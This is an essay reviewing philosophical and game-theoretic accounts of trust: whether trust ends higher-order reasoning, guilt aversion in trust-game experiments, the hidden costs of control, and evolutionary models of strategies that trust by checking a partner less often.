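In *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, Jeff Buechner (2013) compares trust to a way of dealing with what artificial intelligence researchers call frame problems. In a frame problem, reaching a goal reliably seems to require more computation than the agent could ever carry out. People cross roads and make sandwiches without much trouble, although a full description of everything that might matter to either task would be enormous.

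Buechner finds the same difficulty in Baier's work. When A leaves something in B's care, B needs some discretion, because nobody can say in advance what looking after it will involve. A would never trust B if they first had to agree on what to do in every possible circumstance. Buechner also cites Margaret Urban Walker, who notes that someone walking down a street without a care is counting on strangers to keep indefinitely many norms, most of which come to mind only when somebody breaks them. Trust lets people rely on each other without first listing every such circumstance or norm.

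Buechner concludes that a relationship that saves no resources is not one of trust. He says that much of the literature suggests that trust sidesteps an intractable problem, but that nobody had explicitly recognised this or called it an essential feature of trust. Luhmann had already said that trust reduces complexity, but Buechner treats the saving as computational and makes it part of the definition of trust.

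With thirty things that a babysitter might or might not do, instead of ten, there are more than a billion possible evenings. Parents can avoid going through them all without simply trusting her. They could get a rough estimate in a minute by asking a neighbour how many of her last twenty evenings went well. Buechner's argument rules out a complete calculation, but not the quick, incomplete ones that people actually make. The same is true for beliefs about beliefs, which people follow for only a few levels anyway.

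### Trust as a response to goodwill

For Baier, A trusts B when A counts on B's goodwill, and A feels betrayed on finding there was none. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor purely as a professional, without expecting goodwill. Later accounts replaced goodwill with something else. Karen Jones holds that trustworthy people treat being counted on to do something as a reason to do it. In an earlier article, Faulkner says the truster expects the trustee to know about the truster's dependence and to act because of it. For Katherine Hawley, the truster relies on the trustee to meet a commitment.

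These accounts differ in how much A must believe about B's mind. A belief that B wishes A well is first-order, because it is about what B wants. On Faulkner's account, A needs a second-order belief, because A has to expect B to know that A is depending on B. Trust on his account therefore cannot remove the need for second-order beliefs, but it might remove the need for beliefs of a higher order. If A expects B to respond to being counted on, A doesn't have to wonder whether B suspects that A is only pretending to count on B.

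However, A may be able to trust B without attributing benevolence or a commitment to B. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him, and Nguyen doubts that the boy is attributing either to anyone. Nguyen says his account describes one of several forms of trust, and he accepts that A may stop questioning B because A thinks B has goodwill.

By 2017 Faulkner too described the basic form of trust as something people presume. A person who trusts their partner takes it for granted that the partner isn't having an affair. Hearing the partner say "don't worry, I won't be unfaithful" would hardly reassure them, because it raises a question that trust had kept from coming up. Bernard Williams made the same point about a stranger who promises not to murder you. His example illustrates the claim that trust ends higher-order reasoning especially well, because someone who hears such a promise will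 immediately wonder why the stranger thought it was needed.

### Trusting for the benefits

If trust saves so much thought, A might decide to trust B for that reason. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that this would not be full trust, because A's reasons for trusting B to share must bear on whether B will share. The pleasantness of trust, its usefulness and its value to a friendship are not reasons of this kind.

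Suppose A puts the chance that B will share at 0.4. Handing over the money is worth 4 on average, less than the safe 5. If A would also pay 2 for the chance to build a friendship with B, handing over the money is worth 6 and becomes the better choice, even though A still puts the chance that B will share at 0.4. In Pamela Hieronymi's terms, A has entrusted the money to B while doubting B, and A trusts B only as far as A believes that B will share. The more A has to rely on other reasons for handing over the money, the less A trusts B.

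She asks the reader to imagine arranging to meet a friend for dinner and then learning that all of the friend's other friends are celebrating elsewhere that night. The reader goes to the restaurant anyway, full of doubt, and the friend turns up. The friend could fairly complain about the doubt, even though the reader acted as a trusting person would. In a second example, a friend accused of a serious mistake at work says she didn't make it and asks to be trusted. The friend wants to be believed, and nobody can believe her just because it would be kind.

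Holton disagrees. He thinks that someone can decide to trust others while quite unsure that they will come through, as when people in drama classes let themselves fall backwards into the arms of a circle of others. Frost-Arnold (2012), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, also holds that people can choose to trust without evidence that the other will come through. One kind of trust she describes is "coping trust", which people choose in order to simplify their planning.

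Some of this is a disagreement about what to call trust, but Hieronymi's argument does limit what the regress can explain. Parents who want to enjoy a film would enjoy it more if they believed the babysitter was careful, but that gives them no reason to believe it. They can stop thinking about her for the sake of the film, because thinking is something people do and can have practical reasons to stop. So the relief that trust brings can't be A's reason for trusting if trust is a belief, but it can be a reason to try to acquire trust if trust is a habit of not questioning. Ilgner's climbers show that this may take a lot of practice.

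### When to start asking again

A person who doesn't question someone they trust may miss evidence that should make them start questioning. Levy (2022) calls this the paradox of trust in *In Trust We Trust*. Trusting someone exposes a person to serious harm, so precautions are rational, but taking them destroys the trust. If a friend agrees to look after the children and then finds that the parents have installed security cameras, she can rightly say that they don't trust her.

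Some philosophers accept that people will sometimes keep trusting despite contrary evidence. Buechner, following Judith Baker, describes a truster who sees evidence against a friend and stands by the friend anyway, on the grounds that trusting someone includes not giving up at the first bad sign. He thinks this can be a rational way to treat people even when it is an irrational way to form beliefs. Hieronymi's distinction applies here too, because loyalty is a reason to stand by the friend but not to think the friend innocent.

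Neil Levy answers that people can trust by default while staying alert in the background. They notice signs of insincerity or incompetence without deliberately looking for them, and start checking only when something seems wrong. This alertness needs little or no higher-order reasoning, since A can notice that B's story has changed without asking what B thinks A believes. Levy also says that people become more vigilant when more is at stake. If so, raising the stakes might make a truster start calculating again, and an experimenter who saw this happen could not conclude that the truster had been calculating all along.

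One of Levy's cases shows how background alertness can fail. In 2020 a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropologist, well known there for her posts, had died of COVID-19. The neuroscientist later admitted to having invented the anthropologist. People then remembered warning signs, such as the account's use of stock photographs and its requests for donations to be paid to the neuroscientist. Some of those who had been fooled said they should have known. Levy thinks they had behaved reasonably, because a real academic hiding from her employer might have done the same things.

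He also doubts that people can make themselves just slightly less trusting. Most evidence about character is ambiguous, so someone who starts looking for bad signs will find them, and each one makes the next easier to see. A friend's teasing, for example, starts to look sinister. Extra suspicion is also harmful when most people are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts are fake. A warier reader who spots eight of them but also rejects one in ten of the genuine ones loses 99 honest informants.

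That is a strong case for default trust as a policy, at least among people who are mostly honest, but the case for the alarm is weaker. Levy argues that trust could not have survived if people trusted indiscriminately, because cheats would have exploited them until it was no longer worth trusting anyone. But trust might also survive because cheats are rare. Levy also cites evidence that people are much worse at spotting lies than they think and that deceivers are good at imitating the signs of honesty, so background alertness probably works better against a careless babysitter than against a skilled fraud.

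Buechner raises the further problem that, to notice when B is behaving abnormally, A seems to need a list of what is normal and has to keep comparing B with it. This would bring back all the work that trust was supposed to save. Computer scientists have developed forms of reasoning in which a conclusion stands by default until something unusual defeats it, but Buechner says it is a hard question how an agent using them can recognise something unusual without first listing everything that would count as unusual. People evidently manage this some of the time, but neither Buechner nor Levy explains in detail how.

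Hieronymi tentatively suggests that people may need no reason to think others trustworthy, only the absence of reasons against it. Whether that is a sensible default depends on who the others are. Faulkner compares the truster to a blue jay, which does well to avoid bright butterflies as long as most of them taste bad. Edible butterflies that look the same then start to thrive, and it becomes less clear whether the bird should keep avoiding them all. How far the edible ones spread depends on contingent facts about the population, as does how far cheats spread among honest people. Levy accepts that default trust depends on such facts, and would give it up if fraud became so common that trusting did more harm than good.

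### Trusting someone with one thing

A truster can also limit the damage by trusting B only in a particular matter. Nguyen trusts his doctor about medicine but not about jazz. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may find that the friend is wrong about one film's cast, and can question that claim without doubting the rest. Nguyen also separates questions about someone's reliability in general from questions about a particular occasion. A psychologist who studies how memory fails can still trust her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, parents might review once a year whether to keep the babysitter, and not think about it on the evenings in between.

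Baier would have been wary of the yearly review. She called trust a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and Levy thinks that even going back over one's history with a friend can damage it. Faulkner objects to treating limited trust as basic. He argues that A trusts B to do particular things because A trusts B as a person. If he is right, a betrayal in one matter may destroy all of A's trust in B, as when someone discovers that their partner has read their diary and begins to wonder about everything else.

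The limits of trust are also hard to set in advance. Parents who trust a babysitter with their child, but not with their bank account, will still notice if she asks for the password. But looking after a child for an evening involves many things nobody thought to list, which is why the parents had to leave so much to her judgement. Only their background alertness is likely to make them question how she looks after the child, and while they are out they can't see what she is doing.

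## How the trustee's beliefs about being trusted affect the outcome

A babysitter knows that the parents are counting on her, and this may be one reason she looks after the child well. If so, the parents' trust works partly because of a second-order belief, her belief about what they believe. This is the most serious theoretical difficulty for the claim that trust ends higher-order reasoning. Whether it defeats the claim depends on who needs to hold the second-order belief.

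### Guilt in the game of A and B

Let *a* be the probability A assigns to B sharing. A then expects 10*a* from trusting B, and gets nothing if B keeps the money. B cannot see *a* and estimates it as *b*, so B thinks that keeping the money would leave A 10*b* short of what A expected. Let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt, so that each unit of A's disappointment feels to B like losing *g* units of money.

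Keeping is now worth 15 − 10*gb* to B, and sharing is still worth 10. B shares when 10*gb* is at least 5.

| B's sensitivity to guilt (*g*) | B shares if *b* is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | no value is high enough |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 |

Unlike someone who only dislikes inequality, this B may therefore share the money if the partner expects it and keep the money if the partner doesn't.

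### What an act of trust reveals

Suppose B has a *g* of 1 and thinks, before the game starts, that A puts the chance of sharing at only 0.2. Keeping would bring B an extra 5 and guilt of 2, so B plans to keep. Then A trusts B. If A cares only about money, A would have done this only if *a* was at least 0.5, so B has to raise *b* to at least 0.5. The guilt from keeping rises to at least 5, and B shares.

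Game theorists call this kind of reasoning, which infers a player's thinking from their actions, forward induction. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, allow for it by distinguishing B's estimate before A moves from B's estimate afterwards.

If A knows that B has a *g* of at least 1, and believes that B will draw the right conclusion from being trusted, A can be sure that B will share. A is then using a third-order belief, but higher-order beliefs don't change the prediction. When B works out that A is sure, *b* rises to 1 and B has even more reason to share. In Rubinstein's game, no number of private messages could establish common knowledge, but here both players see A's move and know that the other has seen it. If it is also common knowledge that A chooses whatever pays A most on average, the move makes it common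 knowledge that *a* is at least one half, which ends reasoning that could otherwise have gone on for ever.

When *g* is between 0.5 and 1, A's decision to trust does not determine what B will do. A B with a *g* of 0.8 shares if *b* is 0.7 and keeps if *b* is 0.6, and either estimate is consistent with having been trusted. Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If both players are certain that B will share, B's guilt from keeping would be 8, so B shares. If both are certain that B will keep, A never trusts B.

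The inference also depends on A's motives, because generosity makes A's trust a weaker sign of what A expects. Suppose A values each unit that B receives at 0.2 of a unit. Not trusting is now worth 6 to A, while trusting is worth 12 if B shares and 3 if B keeps, so A will trust B whenever *a* is at least one third. If B knows this and has a *g* of 1, being trusted may raise *b* only to one third. The guilt from keeping is then about 3.3, and B keeps. B would need a *g* of 1.5 to be sure of sharing.

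A may also feel guilty. Someone might leave a nephew in charge of the shop, despite doubting that he will do it well, because the nephew expects to be asked and would be hurt otherwise. Attanasi and colleagues analyse a version of the game that includes this kind of guilt. In it, A may trust B while thinking B is very unlikely to share, so B can no longer conclude that *a* is at least one half. B's inference also fails if A trusted out of habit or by mistake.

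If B likes to repay kindness, *b* has the opposite effect, and B becomes *less* willing to share as it rises. A is being kinder when A expects B to keep, because A is then knowingly handing over 15, whereas an A who is sure that B will share intends B to end up with 10. Guilt and reciprocity both depend on second-order beliefs, and A would have to know which of the two motives B has to predict whether a higher *b* makes B more or less willing to share.

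### Do people share because someone expects it?

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested guilt aversion with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In their version of the game, both players get $5 if A doesn't trust B. If A does, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for A. A then gets $12 unless the die shows a one. Nobody tells A what B chose, so if A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one.

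After everyone had chosen, the researchers asked the As to estimate what share of Bs had rolled. They asked the Bs to guess the average estimate of the As who had trusted, and paid $5 for any guess within five percentage points. Of the 45 pairs who played without exchanging messages, 25 As trusted and 20 Bs rolled. On average, Bs who rolled guessed 54%, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 40%. The researchers found a significant difference in the same direction in all five variants of the game they ran.

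They also let some Bs write a note to A first. With notes, 67% of Bs rolled, up from 44%, and 74% of As trusted, up from 56%. When As wrote the notes instead, Bs were no more likely to roll. The notes that made a difference contained promises. Across the two variants in which Bs wrote, 38 of the 48 who promised to roll did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who didn't promise. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that a promise makes A more confident, that B knows this, and that B would now feel worse about letting A down. Reciprocity predicts the opposite, since an A who believes the promise is taking less risk for B's sake and deserves less in return.

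However, the promises changed beliefs much less than they changed behaviour. Bs who had promised guessed that As put the chance at 63%, against 55% for the others. In this game B rolls when *gb* is at least 0.4, so a rise in *b* from 0.55 to 0.63 would change the choice only of people whose *g* is between about 0.63 and 0.73. It would be odd if nearly half the students fell in so narrow a range. Some of the gap in behaviour must arise because Bs chose whether to promise, and those who meant to roll anyway had no reason not to promise. Promising may also make people more likely to roll, apart from any effect on their beliefs.

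The link between beliefs and behaviour has the same weakness. A B who intends to roll may assume that other people can guess this. In that case B's choice produces the second-order belief, not the reverse. Psychologists use the term "false consensus effect" for a related habit, assuming that others think as one does.

When people guess what another player expects from them, they may project their own intentions onto that player. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2010 by asking players what they expected to receive and passing the answer on to the person who would decide. Because the deciders no longer had to guess, projection could not explain any remaining connection between expectations and generosity. The researchers found almost no connection.

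*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of the promise from the effect of the belief in another way. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs, and most of them promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then picked one of each pair to decide, and gave half of these deciders new partners. The deciders knew about the swap and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners did not know whether a swap had happened, so they had the same reasons to expect a roll either way.

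The deciders' second-order beliefs were similar, at 0.76 without a swap and 0.71 with one, a difference that was not significant. But 69% of them rolled for the person they had chatted with, and only 54% for a stranger. Promises made by somebody else had no visible effect on behaviour. Among deciders who had made a promise and then been given a new partner, 54% rolled if the new partner had also received a promise and 52% if the partner had not, although they knew that partners with a promise expected more. On the guilt-aversion account, the higher expectations should have made them more likely to roll. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

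Vanberg's result is good evidence that guilt aversion doesn't explain the whole effect of promises, but not that expectations are irrelevant. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed what promisors thought the other person expected, and the promisors' behaviour changed significantly. The two results are compatible if people mainly feel guilty about expectations they have raised themselves. A babysitter who has told the parents not to worry has raised their expectations, whereas Vanberg's deciders could tell themselves that someone else had raised the stranger's.

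People also differ in how much they mind. Bracht and Regner (2013), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, measured students' proneness to guilt with a psychological questionnaire and found that it helped predict who behaved well in a similar game, even after accounting for second-order beliefs and promises. So *g* seems to correspond to a trait that people carry from one situation to the next. It is less certain how strongly *b* affects what they do.

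### Do trustees draw the right conclusion?

Even if guilt aversion is common, forward induction also requires that trusters trust only when they expect sharing, and that trustees realise this. Charness and Dufwenberg's figures give reasons to doubt both. In one variant, As got $7 for not trusting, so an A who cared only about money needed to be at least 70% sure that B would roll. Without messages, 11 of the 48 As trusted, and those 11 put the chance at 36% on average. They were hoping, being kind or enjoying the gamble, so a B who concluded that they were confident would have been wrong. In the $5 variant, the Bs who didn't roll underestimated the As' confidence. They thought trusting As had put the chance at 40%, but the true average was 51%, and an A who cared only about money would not have trusted below 50%.

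In *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024) studied the same steps more closely in a larger experiment in Milan. They had 320 students play a game in which A and B each get €1 if A ends a partnership. If A continues, B can split €4 equally or take it all. Continuing earns A at least €1 on average only if the chance of a split is at least one half, as in the game of A and B.

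The researchers asked the Bs to imagine that they had taken the €4 and could now give some of it back. Each B wrote down how much they would return if A had thought a split impossible, if A had put the chance at 10%, and so on up to 100%. For 55% of the Bs, the amounts mostly rose with A's expectations, as guilt aversion predicts. For 16% they fell, as reciprocity predicts. Another 5% showed a mixture of the two, 15% would return next to nothing whatever A had thought, and the remaining 9% would return about the same amount each time. The question was hypothetical, and a form with a row for each expectation may have led the Bs to think that expectations ought to matter. Still, their answers were somewhat related to how they then played.

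Most As did what the theory requires. Of those who put the chance of a split at one half or more, 81% continued, compared with 14% of the rest. By forward induction, all Bs who expected A to continue, and who had no reason to think that A knew anything about them, should have inferred that A put the chance of a split at one half or more. Only 43% held this belief. Failing to draw the inference affected what Bs did. Of the Bs whose questionnaire answers implied that they would split the money once they had drawn the inference, only 44% actually split it. The figure was 88% among those who expected A to continue and thought A put the chance of a split at one half or more.

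The researchers asked for B's belief before B could know what A would do, so the 43% is only a rough guide to what people conclude when they see that someone has trusted them. Seeing that trust may make the inference more obvious. But many people who failed to take this fairly short step of reasoning still seem to have had the motive, and trusters can't count on strangers to take that step.

In another part of the experiment, Attanasi and colleagues showed each A the answers of the B they were about to play with, and B knew this. When B was strongly guilt-averse, A continued 59 percentage points more often than in groups who saw no answers. These Bs also became more convinced that A expected a split, but their behaviour changed less than A's. They split the money 23 points more often, and a difference of that size could have arisen by chance about one time in eleven.

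Experimentally changing trustees' second-order beliefs doesn't always change their behaviour much. Attanasi and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which Engler and co-authors altered these beliefs by varying the probability that the game would end by chance after the first transfer. The effect on trustees' behaviour was small.

### Wanting to be thought well of

Being trusted might make B more reliable for reasons other than guilt. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, B may also want A's good opinion. Pettit's *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004) defines trust in its full sense as openly relying on people in the expectation that this will give them more reason to prove reliable. They may respond because they are trustworthy or because they like to be well regarded. By trusting B, A shows B some regard, which B would lose by letting A down.

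The second route makes it possible to trust people who aren't especially virtuous. Suppose that 40% of people would share the money if nobody had shown any faith in them. Trusting would then be worth 4 to A, less than the safe 5. If being trusted leads another 20% of people to share, trusting is worth 6 and A should do it. If A ignores this effect, A will turn down a good bet. The effect is also a proper reason for trust by Hieronymi's test, unlike the pleasantness of trusting, because it bears on whether B will share.

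A cannot be too open about relying on this mechanism, though. If B realises that A thinks poorly of B and is trusting only to flatter B into behaving, the act no longer expresses a good opinion, so B has none to lose. A therefore has to wonder how much B suspects, unless A really does think well of B and has nothing to hide.

Pettit doubts that either route can support trust between people who know each other only through the internet, since people there can conceal who they are. The anonymous experiments are similar, yet many people in them share. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A doesn't know who B is, and an A left with nothing can't be sure that B took the money. So the Bs who rolled probably didn't do so mainly to be thought well of, unless they had the researchers' opinion in mind. The desire for a good opinion is probably much more important outside the laboratory, where parents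 talk to other parents about babysitters.

Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo tested for this sort of responsiveness in an experiment published in 2007. They asked trusters how confident they were that the trustee would come through, gave trustees some evidence about this, and then asked trustees how confident they thought the truster was. Trustees who thought the truster had more confidence in them were more likely to come through. Thinking that the truster was kind or in need strengthened this response but had no effect on its own. The researchers therefore called trust self-fulfilling. The results fit both Pettit's account and guilt aversion, because a trustee who wants to be well regarded and one who hates to disappoint would behave alike here. As in other studies, part of the correlation may come from trustees who had already decided what to do and assumed that others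 could tell.

### Trust as a set of beliefs about beliefs

If the trustee's second-order belief matters so much, trust might be best defined in terms of such beliefs, as the management scholars Mihnea Moldoveanu and Joel Baum proposed in a 2011 article. They treat trust as a state made up of people's beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs. They were interested in networks, where people often have to act together or not at all.

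Suppose five colleagues would each complain about their manager if the other four did too. Anna needs to think that Ben will speak up, not just that he is unhappy, and he will speak up only if he thinks that she and the others will. Someone who knows all five may still fail to bring them together if each doubts what the others think. Moldoveanu and Baum report evidence from a social network that higher-order beliefs help to explain trust and whether people coordinate. People who have already worked well together will also have learned what the others think, so these beliefs could be either a cause or a result of trust and coordination.

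Their definition of trust includes higher-order beliefs, so trust in this sense can't do away with them. But people can hold a belief without having reasoned their way to it. The colleagues may believe that everyone will turn up, and that everyone believes this, because everyone has always turned up. The claim about the regress concerns higher-order *reasoning*, and the definition leaves open whether people who trust each other do any.

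The example also differs from the game of A and B because all five colleagues have to move together. Each is both truster and trustee, so each has to consider what the others expect. In the game, A moves first and alone, and can leave that reasoning to B.

### How control can backfire

If people who are trusted infer that the truster expects a lot of them, people who are controlled may infer that little is expected. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a small minimum (5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game) or leave the agent free to give nothing.

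Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum on what they gave than when the principal left them free to choose, even though a minimum can only help a principal facing purely selfish agents. When asked, most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

Guilt aversion would explain the first complaint. A principal who insists on 10 points probably doesn't expect 40, so an agent who gives little will not feel guilty about disappointing them. The second complaint doesn't require a second-order belief, since people may dislike being restricted whatever the reason. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

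Control can still benefit the principal if enough agents are selfish. Suppose selfish agents give 0 points when free and 10 when that is the required minimum, while cooperative agents give 40 when free and 20 under the same minimum. Each point given is worth two to the principal, so the minimum brings in 20 more from each selfish agent and 40 less from each cooperative one. Control then benefits the principal if more than two thirds of agents are selfish. A higher minimum would also leave agents less room to respond by giving less.

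These harms arise only if the trustee sees the control and takes it as a sign of a low opinion of them. A new shop assistant has no reason to feel distrusted if the shopkeeper has always counted the till every evening, whoever was working, but does have a reason if the counting starts the week after they arrive. Parents who secretly installed a camera would not put the babysitter off unless she found it.

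### Whether A has to think about any of this

To decide whether to trust B, A needs only an estimate of the chance that B will share, and A can get one from experience. Someone who asks strangers in cafés to watch a bag, and has always found it there afterwards, has good grounds for asking again. Some of those strangers may have stayed at their table only because they knew the owner was relying on them. The owner's success rate already includes them, even if the owner never thought about why they stayed. A can therefore benefit from B's second-order beliefs without holding any second-order beliefs.

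The experience does have to come from trusting people. Someone who has only seen how people behave when nobody relies on them will not have seen this effect and will underestimate them. A habitually distrustful person is in that position, and could correct the mistake only by working out how being trusted changes people or by trusting them.

If B is averse to guilt, A can gain by trusting without question. An A who has worked out a probability of 0.6 that B will share will be only moderately disappointed if B keeps, while an A who takes it for granted that B will share has an *a* of 1. If B can tell which kind of person A is, the second A is better protected, because even a B with a *g* of only 0.5 will share. This protection comes from A's expectation, so someone who trusts everyone out of habit but expects nothing doesn't get it, because B then has nothing to feel guilty about.

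B does have to do some higher-order reasoning, or at least notice that A is counting on B. In the Milan experiment, more than half of the trustees failed to do this, and a truster can help by saying plainly what they expect. A truster who wonders how a remark or a precaution will come across is also using higher-order beliefs. For example, parents thinking of phoning the babysitter every half hour might ask themselves whether she would take the calls as concern for the child or as doubt about her. They need to consider this only once, before they go out.

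## Strategies that stop checking or calculating

Parents might phone a new babysitter three times on her first evening to check in, but hardly ever after a few months, because the earlier evenings went well. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model this habit as a strategy in a repeated game and work out when it is advantageous. They start from Luhmann's idea that trust reduces complexity, and are interested in interactions with chatbots and virtual assistants as well as with people.

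### Tit-for-tat with fewer checks

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting gives a higher score in any single round, whatever the other player does, but the same two players meet for about 50 rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

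Tit-for-tat, the best-known way of responding to a partner's moves, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. To copy a move, a player has to find out what it was, which can take effort. Someone who buys goods online, for example, has to spend time checking whether the goods are genuine. Most models leave out this effort, but Han and colleagues subtract 0.25 from the player's payoff for each round of checking.

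The trusting strategy saves some of this cost. It works as follows:

1. Play tit-for-tat, and pay to check the partner's move in every round.
2. Keep a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus the partner's defections.
3. Once the tally reaches a threshold, cooperate without routine checks.
4. From then on, check in each round only with probability *p*. (This *p* is a rate of checking, not A's estimate that B will share.)
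5. If a check finds a defection, go back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

By default, the threshold is 3 and *p* is 0.25. The payoffs below are calculated from these rules and the paper's formulas. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and pay for a check every round, so each earns 0.75 a round. Two trusting players also earn 0.75 in each of the first three rounds. In the other 47, they check one round in four on average, which costs 0.0625 a round, so each earns an average of 0.9375 a round in that stretch and about 0.93 over the whole game. Trust cuts each player's total checking costs from 12.5 to about 3.7.

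Han and colleagues also introduce a rival strategy designed to exploit trust. It cooperates until the truster's tally reaches the threshold, then defects in every round. With *p* at 0.25, the truster takes four rounds on average to detect the defection.

| Rounds | What happens | Truster's total | Exploiter's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both cooperate and check | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| about 4 | The truster cooperates without noticing that the other defects | −4 | 8 |
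| about 43 | Both defect, and the truster checks every time | −10.75 | 0 |
| 50 | Whole game | −12.5 | 10.25 |

The truster averages −0.25 a round and the exploiter about 0.21. Most of the truster's loss comes after the betrayal, from checking 43 times on a partner who always defects. A truster who instead defected without checking after the betrayal would lose only 1.75 over the whole game. Luhmann noted that settled distrust also saves effort, but the trusting strategy can only trust or check every move.

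The exploiter outscores the truster it is playing against but scores far less than the other trusters. In a population almost entirely of trusters, an exploiter averages 0.21 a round while the trusters average 0.93, because eight points from four defections don't make up for 43 lost rounds of cooperation. A player who always cooperates and never checks would average 1 in that population, so checking is worthwhile only while there are enough defectors to catch.

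### When the trusting strategy spreads

To see which strategies last, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who sometimes copy one another. Each player uses one of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, trust or exploit. Players are only slightly more likely to copy someone who earns more. For example, a player earning 0.75 who compares themselves with one earning 0.93 switches to the other's strategy about 50.4% of the time. Occasionally a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. The researchers then calculate how much of the time the whole population uses each strategy.

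When checking is free, the population spends most of its time using either tit-for-tat or the trusting strategy. As the cost of checking rises, tit-for-tat quickly becomes rare, and trust is the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3. When the cost is very high, most players always defect. Even then, players cooperate more when the trusting and exploiting strategies are available.

Higher stakes don't always favour trust. Han and colleagues multiply the game's payoffs by factors from 0.1 to 1,000 and keep the cost of a check fixed. At 0.1, a round of mutual cooperation is worth less than a check, and the players mostly defect. In games of about 20 rounds, trust does best at medium stakes, but at a factor of 1,000 it almost disappears and exploiters take over. The researchers explain that one successful defection then brings a very large gain, and a short relationship leaves little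 time to make up for it. In longer games, trust remains the most common strategy even at high stakes.

Part of this effect may come from how the model represents learning. Players copy each other according to the difference in their payoffs, so multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 also makes them almost always copy whoever earns more. The model can't separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of more accurate copying. Holding the checking cost fixed is also odd, since people usually spend more on checking a house purchase than on checking their change.

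Cooperation can also rise without any trusters, so more cooperation in a population does not always indicate more trust. In short games with very high stakes, most players are exploiters, who cooperate for the first three rounds and therefore cooperate more than players who always defect.

### How often to keep checking

A truster who checks often loses payoff to needless checks, and one who rarely checks lets exploiters continue for many rounds. The best rate depends on how common exploiters are. With the default payoffs, if one partner in ten is an exploiter and the rest are trusters, a player does best by checking about one round in twelve. If half are exploiters, the best rate is about one in four, which is the model's default.

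The number of exploiters also depends on how often trusters check. If trusters in a 50-round game check less than about once every 29 rounds, an exploiter among them earns more than they do. Han and colleagues find that when trusters check too rarely, tit-for-tat takes over if each check reduces a player's payoff only slightly, exploiters take over if the reduction is moderate, and players who always defect take over if it is large.

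When checking takes little effort but trusters rarely do it, adding the trusting and exploiting strategies lowers cooperation. Without these strategies, tit-for-tat players would have checked every move and kept defectors from spreading. Trusters who rarely check allow exploiters to thrive, and once exploiters are common, cooperating is no longer worthwhile. The benefit of trust in this model therefore depends on continued checking. Parents who stop phoning altogether because the babysitter has never let them down are using a different and riskier strategy.

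*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to games in which cooperation is easier to achieve. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Trusters are still fairly common in this game but don't raise the level of cooperation. Players who always cooperate do raise it, and they lose no payoff to checking. Trust helps cooperation most in games where the temptation to defect is high.

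This changes if players sometimes defect by accident. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 2% of the time. The first slip comes after about 25 rounds on average. The other player retaliates, the first then retaliates, and each alternates between getting 2 and losing 1. That averages 0.5 a round, or 0.25 after subtracting 0.25 for checking, which is a third of what they earned before. A truster past the threshold misses three slips out of four and keeps cooperating, so this cycle of retaliation usually doesn't start.

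Perret and colleagues find that trust then raises cooperation in stag hunts as well, and that in the prisoner's dilemma it helps most when players make errors 2% or 3% of the time. Trusters become less common as errors increase, because players who always defect become more common. The best rate of checking also differs between games. Lowering the probability of checking, *p*, from 0.25 to 0.04 increases cooperation in the stag hunt, where overlooking a defection does little harm, but reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma.

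The trusters in both models cannot forgive, as real people can. After one bad check, a truster never trusts that partner again, even if the partner slipped by accident and then cooperates for years. Perret and colleagues say that letting players rebuild trust might lead to more cooperation, but might also help exploiters who know how to apologise. Perret and colleagues also chose the threshold and the rate of checking themselves, so the model doesn't show which values would evolve.

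### Why a tally is not a theory of mind

The trusting strategy removes checking, one of the three activities that trust might stop. It cannot remove higher-order reasoning because the model contains none. A truster counts the partner's moves and never considers why the partner made them, either before the tally reaches three or afterwards. The same tally would work for one of Han and colleagues' examples of checking, finding out whether a machine's coffee is getting worse, although a coffee machine has no beliefs or intentions.

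A truster who asked what the partner wanted would treat early cooperation as weaker evidence, as in Ray and colleagues' simulated game. Such a truster might demand a longer record, and an exploiter who expected that might wait longer. Han and colleagues leave out this contest by giving the exploiter the same threshold as the truster, so the exploiter in effect knows exactly when the truster stops checking.

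Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust, since a real exploiter would have to find out the threshold. But an exploiter doesn't need to know it exactly. One who defects a round too early is caught at once and earns 3.5 in total. One who cooperates for 20 rounds before defecting earns about 23, more than twice as much as one who defects as soon as the truster trusts, because cooperation earns more than the mutual defection that follows discovery. A patient exploiter could therefore do well knowing only that most people start trusting within 20 rounds. Keeping the threshold secret, as Han and colleagues recommend, gives little protection against this strategy.

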